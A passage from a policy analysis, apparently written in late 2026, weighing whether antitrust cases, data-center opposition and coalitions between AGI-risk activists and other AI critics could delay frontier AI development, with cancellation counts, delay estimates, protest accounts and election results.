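A government case filed against an AI company in December 2026 would lead to a remedy in mid-2031 if it took as long as the Microsoft case, or in January 2036 if it took as long as the Bell break-up.

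Some forecasters think that would be far too late. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately made a substantial slowdown. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

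They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Simple extrapolations from this and other data gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. If AI is already speeding up research this much, waiting for a remedy has another drawback, because losing compute causes less delay once AI does much of the research.

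Others find this forecast too confident. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, though Zvi would be surprised not to see something close by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real work. According to Naam, data on OpenAI's internal use of AI show that the length of task AI can complete with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If so, there may be more time, though Naam had much less data from Anthropic, the company METR reported on.

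The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a panel of AI experts surveyed in April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median date of 2047.

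These dates are now hard to rely on. The same experts expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI would have 80 percent reliability on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The survey also came before METR's report, which changed other forecasters' minds.

If the AI Futures Project is right, a new antitrust case would still be years from a remedy when AI took over AI research. On the experts' longer timeline, even a case as slow as the Bell break-up would probably finish before then, but the extra competition would also have time to speed up research, as it did in telecommunications.

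A break-up is most likely to cause a useful delay if AGI arrives shortly after the remedy, perhaps between 2031 and 2036. The break-up would then have to slow research within its first few years, but the Bell break-up did not slow the telephone industry even briefly. A lawsuit can have effects before it ends. IBM announced its new software policy only five months after the government sued, but that policy made it easier for other companies to enter the market.

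## What campaigns over near-term harms have delayed so far

Antitrust pressure on AI companies has so far consisted mostly of reviews and negotiations, and there is no sign that it has delayed a training run. Campaigns against data centers have had more visible results. By one count, they stopped projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026, but developers may have built some of them elsewhere and would never have built others.

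### Reviews of the cloud partnerships

Between 2023 and 2025, authorities in Britain, the European Union and the United States examined the deals that tie OpenAI to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon and Google. None blocked a deal or attached conditions to one.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent longest on Microsoft and OpenAI. It began asking for comments in December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then reinstated him, possibly with Microsoft's help. The CMA suspected that Microsoft had gone from influencing OpenAI's policy to controlling it. Fifteen months later, the CMA decided that this had not happened and that it therefore had no power to review the deal. Meanwhile, Microsoft had put more money into OpenAI. Critics suspected that government pressure to promote economic growth had affected the outcome, according to TechRadar's *UK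 regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*.

The CMA's reasoning in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* is discouraging for anyone who wants delay. Microsoft had been OpenAI's only supplier of computing power until it loosened that arrangement in January 2025. This let OpenAI pursue Stargate, a data center venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that started at $100 billion. The CMA gave the change particular weight because it made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, so the change weakened the case for intervention while giving OpenAI access to more compute. OpenAI had ample reason to want more chips anyway, and the review may have had nothing to do with the change. If the review did contribute, it probably sped up frontier development.

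The European Commission also concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. In June 2024 it was asking whether exclusivity clauses in the deal could hurt competitors, according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*. Removing such clauses would have had about the same effect as the change in January 2025.

Amazon's deal with Anthropic fell below the thresholds for British merger review because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found no market in which the partnership accounted for 25 percent of supply, according to Silicon Republic's *UK competition watchdog closes Amazon-Anthropic probe*. The CMA closed its inquiry into Google's deal with Anthropic in November 2024, less than four months after asking for comments, because that deal did not qualify as a merger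 either.

In the United States, the FTC studied all three partnerships, which involved more than $20 billion of investment, but challenged none of them. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), states that it does not assess whether anyone broke the law.

The cloud companies have invested far more since then. According to the consultancy Fideres, Amazon has raised its commitment to Anthropic from $8 billion to as much as $33 billion and is investing $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft has taken a stake in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. There is no sign in these totals that the reviews made investors more cautious.

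Blocking the deals early might have mattered more. In 2024 Perault, a technology policy researcher whose consulting clients include technology companies, defended Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, arguing that they had probably improved its products and helped make it a strong rival to OpenAI. If that is right, an authority that had stopped the investments in 2023 might have held back a company that is now at the frontier. That opportunity has passed, since Anthropic can now raise money from many other investors.

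### Google's stake in Anthropic

The US Justice Department came closer to cutting one of these ties. After winning its case against Google's search monopoly, it asked the court in November 2024 to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale could lower its value and make it harder to raise capital, which are effects that someone trying to slow the company would want.

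The department dropped the demand in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences for AI, and asked only for advance notice of future investments. Google was still an investor when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026.

The judge's September 2025 decision affected AI, but not in a way that would slow research. It barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI companies.

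### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control, leaving the nonprofit with shares in the company. Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI for departing from its original mission. Former employees and dozens of nonprofits asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. Encode, the youth organization that Leicht recommends as a model, supported Musk's request for an injunction.

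This campaign had an unusually good chance of costing a frontier developer money. SoftBank had agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI but could cut the total to $20 billion if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025. A long enough delay would have let SoftBank make that cut even if opponents never won in court.

In March 2025 a judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring. In May OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and in October it completed a revised restructuring. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company and kept the power to appoint the company's board. The attorneys general also secured a commitment that the nonprofit's safety committee could halt model releases. OpenAI met SoftBank's deadline and received the full investment.

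The campaigners won real concessions. The safety committee could someday use its power to delay a release, and the nonprofit still controls the company, so it could in principle tell it to slow down. But OpenAI is not known to have lost any funding, and its $110 billion funding round followed four months later.

### How many data centers local opposition has stopped

Opponents of data centers have won much more often. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, about a billion-dollar data center reportedly meant for Meta. More than a hundred spoke against it, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m. The township imposed a six-month moratorium and the developer withdrew, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. A billion dollars is what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend on capital investments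 about every ten hours.

Three organizations publish national counts of canceled or delayed data center projects. Heatmap, a climate and energy news company, counts projects canceled after local opposition. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports Heatmap's figures for 2025, and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports those for 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) also includes delayed projects, and Fortune (2026) reports the group's total for 2025. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives a count by the third organization, Relae.

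| Count | Period | What it includes | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 2025 | Canceled | At least 25 | More than $50 billion |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or stalled | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Heatmap | January–September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | At least $260 billion |
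| Heatmap | July–September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | About $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

The trend is clearly upward, but the totals are rough. Heatmap's figure for the third quarter of 2026 is twice Relae's, and Heatmap thinks its own is too low because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their cost. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects on Relae's list, formally rejecting seven and using zoning bans against four. Developers withdrew the other five.

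In January 2026, residents and activists were contesting only 99 of the 770 data centers planned across the country, according to Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*. About 40 percent of projects that faced sustained opposition in 2025 were canceled. At that rate, about 40 of the 99 contested projects would be canceled, or 5 percent of all those planned. The cancellation rate has since risen. By October, developers had canceled about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026, and roughly $1 trillion of planned investment faced some opposition.

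The $260 billion in canceled projects is not directly comparable to the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend on AI and data centers this year, because companies would have spread the cost of the canceled projects over several years. Some of those projects were also probably never serious, since developers often apply in several places for one data center. When the utility company Exelon introduced rules to filter out weak applications, the data center demand it expected fell by 40 percent, according to Reason's *Greg Abbott Once Called Texas the 'Epicenter' of AI* (2026).

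The projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts in total, which was also small compared with what companies were planning. In August 2026, Nvidia announced more than $100 billion in guarantees for a single 8-gigawatt project in Ohio that will power OpenAI, according to Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026).

### State pauses and the federal bill

State governments can stop many projects at once. In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a data center moratorium, after Maine's governor vetoed one in April. For up to a year, New York will not issue environmental permits for new data centers that use 50 megawatts or more. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted development at $10 billion. The order exempts projects that already have their permits, according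 to Engadget's *New York enacts first US ban on data center construction*.

Texas matters more because it accounts for nearly 30 percent of the American data center capacity due to open in 2028, according to an estimate cited in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), an article hostile to the moratoria. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centers from connecting to the main state grid until regulators had audited them. In September he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits. About 300 large data centers faced possible delays, but the order left out many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

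The agency resumed reviewing permits on November 16, before the audit was finished. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, cites a Politico report that the first new permit appears to have gone to SpaceX, xAI's parent company. Work on existing projects had continued during the pause. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at Stargate's site in Abilene by September 10, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around November 1.

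A longer pause may follow. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, promised to ban all new approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. She takes office on January 19, and the legislative session runs until May. Zeitlin reports in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* that companies have 25 gigawatts under construction in Texas and permits for another 4.6, while about 90 more are only announced or under study. An investor who reviewed an interview with Hinojosa understood the ban to cover only new permits. If so, it would affect computing power that companies hope to have in several years, but little of what they will use in 2027.

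In the days after the election, shares fell by 12.5 percent at SpaceX, 9 percent at Oracle and almost 19 percent at CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. This is some of the best evidence that opposition to AI can raise companies' cost of capital, although Democrats won Congress in the same election and investors may have feared other laws.

Congress has not passed a moratorium on AI data centers. Senator Sanders introduced a moratorium bill in March, and Representative Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in the House in June. It would ban building or upgrading large AI data centers until Congress passes laws that meet a long list of conditions, including federal approval of AI products before release, a local veto over each site and protection against higher electricity bills. In July the idea still had few supporters, and the House energy committee was not considering it, according to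 *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026). By November the House bill had 20 co-sponsors, while a House bill to ban superintelligence, introduced three months after that one, had 12. The difference is weak evidence that legislators find data centers a much easier cause to support.

The election improved the chances of a national moratorium. Voters in 40 places across ten states considered local limits on data centers and approved nearly all of them, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*. Two weeks later, leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump could veto the bill.

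A much milder measure has gone further. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill that would make state regulators consider charging large data centers the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Even if it becomes law, it would mainly change who pays for the electricity.

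### Relocation and shortages

Some canceled data centers reappear elsewhere, as critics of local bans predicted. After opponents stopped one in Matthews, North Carolina, the developer proposed a similar project a hundred miles north. A reader of Understanding AI pointed out that the new site covered 1,800 acres, compared with 120 in Matthews. The data center operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's moratorium would probably push investment into other states (*New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026)). Digital Realty has an interest in saying so, but it is also one of the companies that would be moving their investment.

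Companies can also build despite the opposition. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, and construction began within weeks. Some developers are suing to overturn local refusals, and the Trump administration wants to offer federal land partly to get around state and local opposition, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026).

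Other projects are late for reasons unrelated to protest. In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency named slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into a finished chip) as limits on growth. It also found that projects planned in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia need far more electricity than the local grids can supply, so companies will not build them all. A campaign that stops one of the surplus projects can claim a victory without reducing anyone's eventual computing power.

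Whether a cancellation matters depends on what is scarcest. Suppose a company has enough chips for ten data centers. If it has found 12 sites with power, it can lose one and still use all its chips. If it has found only nine, losing one leaves more chips idle until it finds a replacement. Brandt Vermillion of the research company Modo Energy told Zeitlin that if Hinojosa's ban applies only to projects without permits, getting enough chips should be the bigger worry for data center development in Texas. In that case, local opposition is doing little to slow frontier development now. It could do more in a few years if chips become plentiful while sites with power run short.

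### How much delay this could amount to

The formula for a one-time loss of compute gives a rough upper limit on the delay. Suppose cancellations remove 5 percent of the leading developer's compute and none of it is replaced. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, the best guess used earlier, the developer loses about five days. Without software progress, it loses 12 days. A 20 percent cut would delay it by three weeks on the best guess and seven weeks without software progress.

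Opposition could also slow the growth of training compute year after year. If it cut that growth from fivefold to fourfold a year while software kept improving at the same pace, a threshold two years away would be reached about six weeks late. Slowing growth that much would be a major success for the campaigns, since after two years the developer would have 36 percent less compute than it would otherwise have had.

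Companies have also caused delays of similar length to their own models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October 2026, over its alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited about a month longer for a new model. That wait is weak evidence about the pace of research, which can continue while a model stays unreleased. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run by at least six weeks is closer to what people who fear AGI want, because it delays the model's development and not just its release.

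In both cases the delay is easier to identify than any delay from a data center campaign, because the company had a plan and changed it for a stated reason. But neither decision slowed Google, which kept releasing models throughout. Both decisions also came amid public pressure, after serious safety failures and when lawmakers and regulators were already paying attention. Campaigns over near-term harms may have added to that pressure, but nobody can say by how much.

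### What would show that a campaign worked

Counting canceled data centers is not enough to show that a campaign delayed frontier capabilities. A researcher would also have to show that the company would otherwise have built the data center, that a frontier developer would have used it, that the developer didn't find the same computing power elsewhere, and that no rival reached the same capabilities on time.

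Close decisions by local planning boards could help with the first of these. Projects that a board rejects by one vote should otherwise resemble those it approves by one vote. A researcher could follow both groups for three years and compare how much computing power the projects' intended users had in operation worldwide. Counting only what got built on the disputed land would treat projects that moved elsewhere as if they had been stopped. The November ballot measures are less useful because voters approved nearly all of them, leaving few defeats for comparison.

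A researcher could also test the effect of the Texas pause. Abbott's August order covered the main state grid, which serves about 90 percent of the state, so projects there could be compared with projects in the rest of Texas. The comparison would exaggerate the effect if companies moved projects off the main grid to avoid the pause. Either study would also need the dates of chip deliveries and grid connections, to separate the effect of the pause from shortages that would have delayed the same projects anyway.

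Large data centers take years to build, so most of the computing power lost to cancellations in 2026 would have come into use in 2028 or later. Even then, a delay of a few weeks would be hard to detect, because the capabilities of new models improve in jumps at irregular intervals. Measuring the lost computing power and estimating the delay from it would be more practical, but the estimate would depend on uncertain assumptions about software progress.

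Someone deciding whether to fund these campaigns needs to know how much their own support would add, since many local groups won without help from anyone worried about AGI. A funder could estimate this by giving grants to a random selection of similar groups, then comparing how often the funded and unfunded groups stop a project and how much computing power the companies involved end up with.

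## Whether the alliances hold and persuade

In 2026, people who fear AGI campaigned alongside people with other complaints about AI, and some on each side disliked what the other brought to the campaign.

### From one London march to two

On February 28, 2026, PauseAI marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google with Pull the Plug, a new group founded by a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. PauseAI's narrow demand for the day was that the head of every AI company support a pause "in principle", meaning that they would back one if every other developer paused too and independent auditors checked compliance. Pull the Plug mainly proposes that legally binding citizens' assemblies decide how AI develops.

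About 300 people were at the march at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. A volunteer wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) that "thousands" attended, but PauseAI's own figure is also about 300. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, told the crowd that its members disagreed about many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Many marchers were worried about data centers' use of water or about companies training models on artists' work.

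In *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI's British branch calls the march "a great success of coalition building" and says that PauseAI and Pull the Plug brought equal numbers. Another marcher guessed from online sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought three people for every one from PauseAI. If that guess is closer to the truth, PauseAI supplied the march's demand, but most of the crowd had come for other reasons.

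Understanding AI quotes Phil Hazelden, a programmer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, as complaining that the march felt like "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". Hazelden could not see the relevance of a speech attacking monopoly power, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a monopoly. An alliance against corporate concentration is supposed to benefit people like Hazelden, but Hazelden did not want to march with such allies again.

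sayyesdono, in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, had the opposite complaint. This marcher heard too much "doomer" talk about AGI, which seemed like hype and had little to do with how most people encounter AI. The same marcher was still encouraged to see such different groups together. A full-time PauseAI volunteer was more positive, and thought that sharing the event had diluted the message only slightly while bringing in more people.

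After the march, participants discussed in small groups what should be done about AI. One table reported that the thing all its members could agree on was that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

In the autumn the two groups held separate marches two weeks apart. PauseAI UK drew about 1,000 people on November 21 to demand a pause in advanced AI, and the marchers quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* talked about extinction. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people to Downing Street on December 5. These marchers wanted tighter regulation and a pause in data center expansion. One called AI "really representative of corporate power" in ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026).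 Pull the Plug's invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists surveillance, misinformation, copyright theft and environmental damage, but not extinction.

The groups may not have quarreled, since marching separately also let each recruit its own supporters. But PauseAI clearly did not need a partner to grow. It had estimated that attendance at its protests doubled about every seven months, which projected to about 700 people in November. More came, possibly because of the attack on Hugging Face and the laboratories' own warnings.

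### A single demand in San Francisco

Three weeks after the joint London march, about 200 people joined a protest in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race. Earlier American protests about AI safety had drawn closer to 25. The lead organizer, Michaël Trazzi, told Understanding AI that the aim was to make a request that AI companies' leaders and employees could support, rather than to gather the biggest possible anti-AI crowd. Trazzi chose to ask each company to pause if everyone else did too.

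Trazzi had made a similar request of Google DeepMind during a hunger strike outside its London office in September 2025. Four months later, a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company joined. "I think so," Hassabis replied, which answered the hunger strikers' question but did not commit Google to anything.

The request was easy to support partly because it left out the details of a pause, which supporters would probably have disagreed about. But the London march had made almost the same request, so the wording does not explain why London caused more friction. In San Francisco, some speakers talked about chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves, but most of the protesters the reporter met mainly feared that AI would take over and kill people. The crowd largely agreed with the organizers about the reason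 for the protest.

### A declaration from left and right

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, brought together people who rarely agree. More than 900 individuals and 313 organizations have signed it, including Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; evangelical leaders; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; Progressive Democrats of America; and PauseAI.

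One of the declaration's 33 principles would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Another opposes AI monopolies, partly because they "stifle innovation". A person who fears AGI and an antimonopoly campaigner can both sign, but the principle on monopolies treats slower innovation as a harm. The declaration does not rank its principles or explain what to do if breaking up a monopoly would speed up research on superintelligence.

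Some signatories put their reservations in writing. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, said it supported "the spirit" of the principles and added a statement about the dignity of work. It listed eight policies of its own, including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection, none of which concerns superintelligence. The Project Liberty Institute said the provisions on liability and on keeping AI competitive would need more work before they became policy. These statements make it harder to claim later that the signatories agreed on more than they did.

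Supporting a bill is better evidence of an alliance than signing a declaration, because a bill has opponents and specific consequences. SAG-AFTRA had given this kind of support in 2024, when it endorsed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. The governor vetoed the bill.

Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), published with the declaration, bears on whether people who fear AGI need to borrow a more popular cause. It surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online in February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Given two statements to choose between, 69 percent preferred preventing AI monopolies and sharing the benefits broadly, while 16 percent preferred letting concentration take its course. In a separate question, 69 percent favored prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and 9 percent were against. The exact match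 means little, because the two questions took different forms and the institute, which supports the declaration, wrote the statements. Still, the results give no sign that opposing monopoly is the more popular cause. But polls like this measure agreement, and people may not act on views they agree with.

### Rival candidates in the primaries

The alliance between people who fear AGI and the left was weakest when they had to choose candidates. Some speakers in San Francisco were excited to have Senator Bernie Sanders on their side. But that same month, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam in a North Carolina primary against the incumbent Democrat, Valerie Foushee. Public First, a network of political committees that campaigns for stricter AI rules with money from Anthropic and others, supported Foushee. One of its committees spent more than $1.6 million to help her, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and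 Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, and she won narrowly.

In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Wiener won the seat in November with help from Public First. The race was about much more than AI, so backing different candidates does not mean that progressives and AI safety donors disagreed about AI policy. But progressives whose candidate lost to one backed by Public First have a reason to distrust the next offer from AI safety donors.

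The source of the money is a particular problem for an alliance against corporate power. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, says the fight between the AI political committees "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". OpenAI's president helps fund Leading the Future, the network that opposes Public First. Antimonopoly campaigners could reasonably see both groups as ways for AI companies to influence who regulates them.

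Mentioning extinction can also put off people on the left. The labor journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks about existential risk had been "alienating among certain people on the labor left", some of whom think companies exaggerate what AI can do. A politician who talks about extinction to help unite the two camps may therefore lose supporters on the left.

### What the November elections showed

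In one midterm exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Neither result shows whether voters were worried about extinction, their jobs or their electricity bills.

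The campaigns suggest that household bills and resentment of rich companies mattered more than the risk of extinction. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews unseated Senator Darline Graham after running ads against "Data Center Darline" that accused Graham of caring more about the president's data center than about the cost of living, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). At least 47 winning candidates for Congress had supported a national moratorium on data centers, according to a count by the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, cited in Slade, Stockton and colleagues' *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*. Democrats did well almost everywhere, so the count does not show how many of these candidates won because they supported the moratorium.

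Newsweek also rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were boosters. This would be weak evidence that voters punished them for supporting AI if a similar share of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters.

The two parties' average ratings were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They clearly differed only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Voters had been less divided on data centers in mid-2026. Someone who joins the campaign against data centers to win votes for slowing AI is therefore taking sides in the AI dispute that most divides Congress by party.

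The more direct approach of campaigning openly for AI safety also had some success. Public First spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, many of them in safe seats. Public First's most expensive loss came in a Manhattan primary in June, when it spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. The results show that candidates known for regulating AI can win, but they are too mixed to show whether this approach works better than campaigning against data centers.

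### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Some campaigners against AI's present harms avoid people who fear AGI because they think stories about extinction distract the public from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three preregistered experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their bigger concern.

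An antimonopoly group therefore probably has little to fear if an ally mentions extinction in public. The experiments do not show whether the two concerns compete for other things, such as a legislator's time. For example, a committee with only one AI hearing in a month would have to choose between superintelligence and cloud companies.

Extinction is not a good recruiting message, even though raising it does not harm other causes. It came last when Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans which messages would make them most likely to act. Transformer reports that Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. PauseAI UK already uses killer robots and job loss as a "stepping stone" toward discussing extinction. It tells people that this is where the discussion is going, and it regards its name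 as a safeguard because anyone who joins can see that the group wants a pause.

Climate campaigners have faced a similar choice, and the evidence is mixed on whether emphasizing other benefits of climate action wins them support. *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (Bain et al., 2016) reports a survey of 6,196 people in 24 countries. People who thought climate action would also bring economic development or a more caring society were more willing to act, whether or not they considered climate change important. But a survey can't show that telling people about these benefits would change their minds. *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) found that doing so barely changed support among Americans. If AI is similar, arguing about monopoly may attract people who already dislike monopolies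 without persuading many others.

### When the audience discovers the sponsor

The AI industry also campaigns on other subjects. Before the Texas primary in March, a committee in the Leading the Future network ran an ad that praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad never explicitly mentioned AI, although the network exists to influence AI policy.

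Experiments suggest that concealment of this kind works until people find out. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) compared attack ads from candidates with attack ads from outside groups. The groups' ads were more effective on average, but the advantage disappeared when viewers learned who the groups' donors were. *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau and colleagues, 2007) studied companies that campaign through groups whose names hide who is paying. These campaigns moved opinion in the companies' favor, but exposing them as deliberately misleading turned people against the companies.

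Both experiments concern American advertising, not AI, and an antimonopoly group with its own members is not a front group. But a donor who secretly paid for letters about a merger would be relying on nobody finding out throughout the case, while a rich company's lawyers looked for reasons to discredit the complaints.

### The spotted owl

The best-known case of a substitute issue comes from the Pacific Northwest. In the 1980s, environmental groups wanted to stop logging in old-growth forests on federal land, but no law protected old trees as such. Federal law did protect wildlife, and the northern spotted owl depends on old forest, so the groups sued to protect the owl.

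They won a great deal. The government listed the owl as a threatened species in 1990. A year later, Judge William Dwyer stopped new timber sales in owl habitat in the region's national forests until the Forest Service adopted a lawful plan to protect the owl. The Northwest Forest Plan of 1994 covered about 24 million acres of federal land and set the expected timber harvest at about a quarter of its 1980s level.

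Some campaigners were frank about their motive. In 1988 Andy Stahl of the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund called the northern spotted owl a surrogate for the forest, and joked that if it hadn't evolved in the Northwest, environmentalists would have had to genetically engineer it. Opponents quoted the joke for years as proof that the concern for owls was a pretext. This hurt the campaigners politically but didn't defeat their legal case, which depended on whether logging threatened the owl, not on their motives. Loggers and mill towns blamed the owl for lost jobs, though economists disagree about how many jobs were lost because of it, since mechanization was already reducing employment. In 1995 Congress temporarily exempted many timber sales from environmental laws.

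The owl kept declining despite the plan, partly because the larger barred owl moved into its territory. The campaign had sued in the owl's name, but it helped the forest more than the owl.

This is encouraging for someone who wants to use a borrowed legal argument, but protecting the owl meant leaving old trees standing, which was what the campaigners wanted. Protecting competition between AI laboratories may instead speed up their work. A campaign against data centers is closer to the owl case, provided that companies do not build elsewhere.

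### What keeps an alliance together

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement holds together despite many internal disagreements because its members share the overall goal of slowing and reversing global warming. Rogers was unsure whether groups concerned with AI could find such a goal, and suggested that they meet regularly to look for one. PauseAI US avoids this problem by accepting members whatever their reason for concern, as long as they support its proposals.

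An alliance against concentration needs a specific demand. "Stop Big Tech" would attract both antimonopoly campaigners and people who fear AGI, but it could take them years to discover that they meant different things by it. Asking an authority to stop a particular cloud company from investing in a particular laboratory would reveal any disagreement at once, because each side could check whether the remedy would serve its purpose before putting money or effort into the campaign.

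The allies can then state their different reasons publicly, as the AFL-CIO Tech Institute did. They would not appear completely united, but opponents could not expose one ally's worry about extinction, because it would already be public. People like Hazelden would also avoid seeming to endorse every speech at a joint event.

The allies should also decide in advance when the alliance ends. Suppose an antimonopoly group and a donor who fears AGI jointly oppose a merger of two laboratories. They could agree that the funding will continue until the antitrust authority rules on the merger, whatever the group says about other issues. After that, the group would be free to oppose an antitrust exemption that the donor wants for a pacing agreement, and neither could accuse the other of betrayal.

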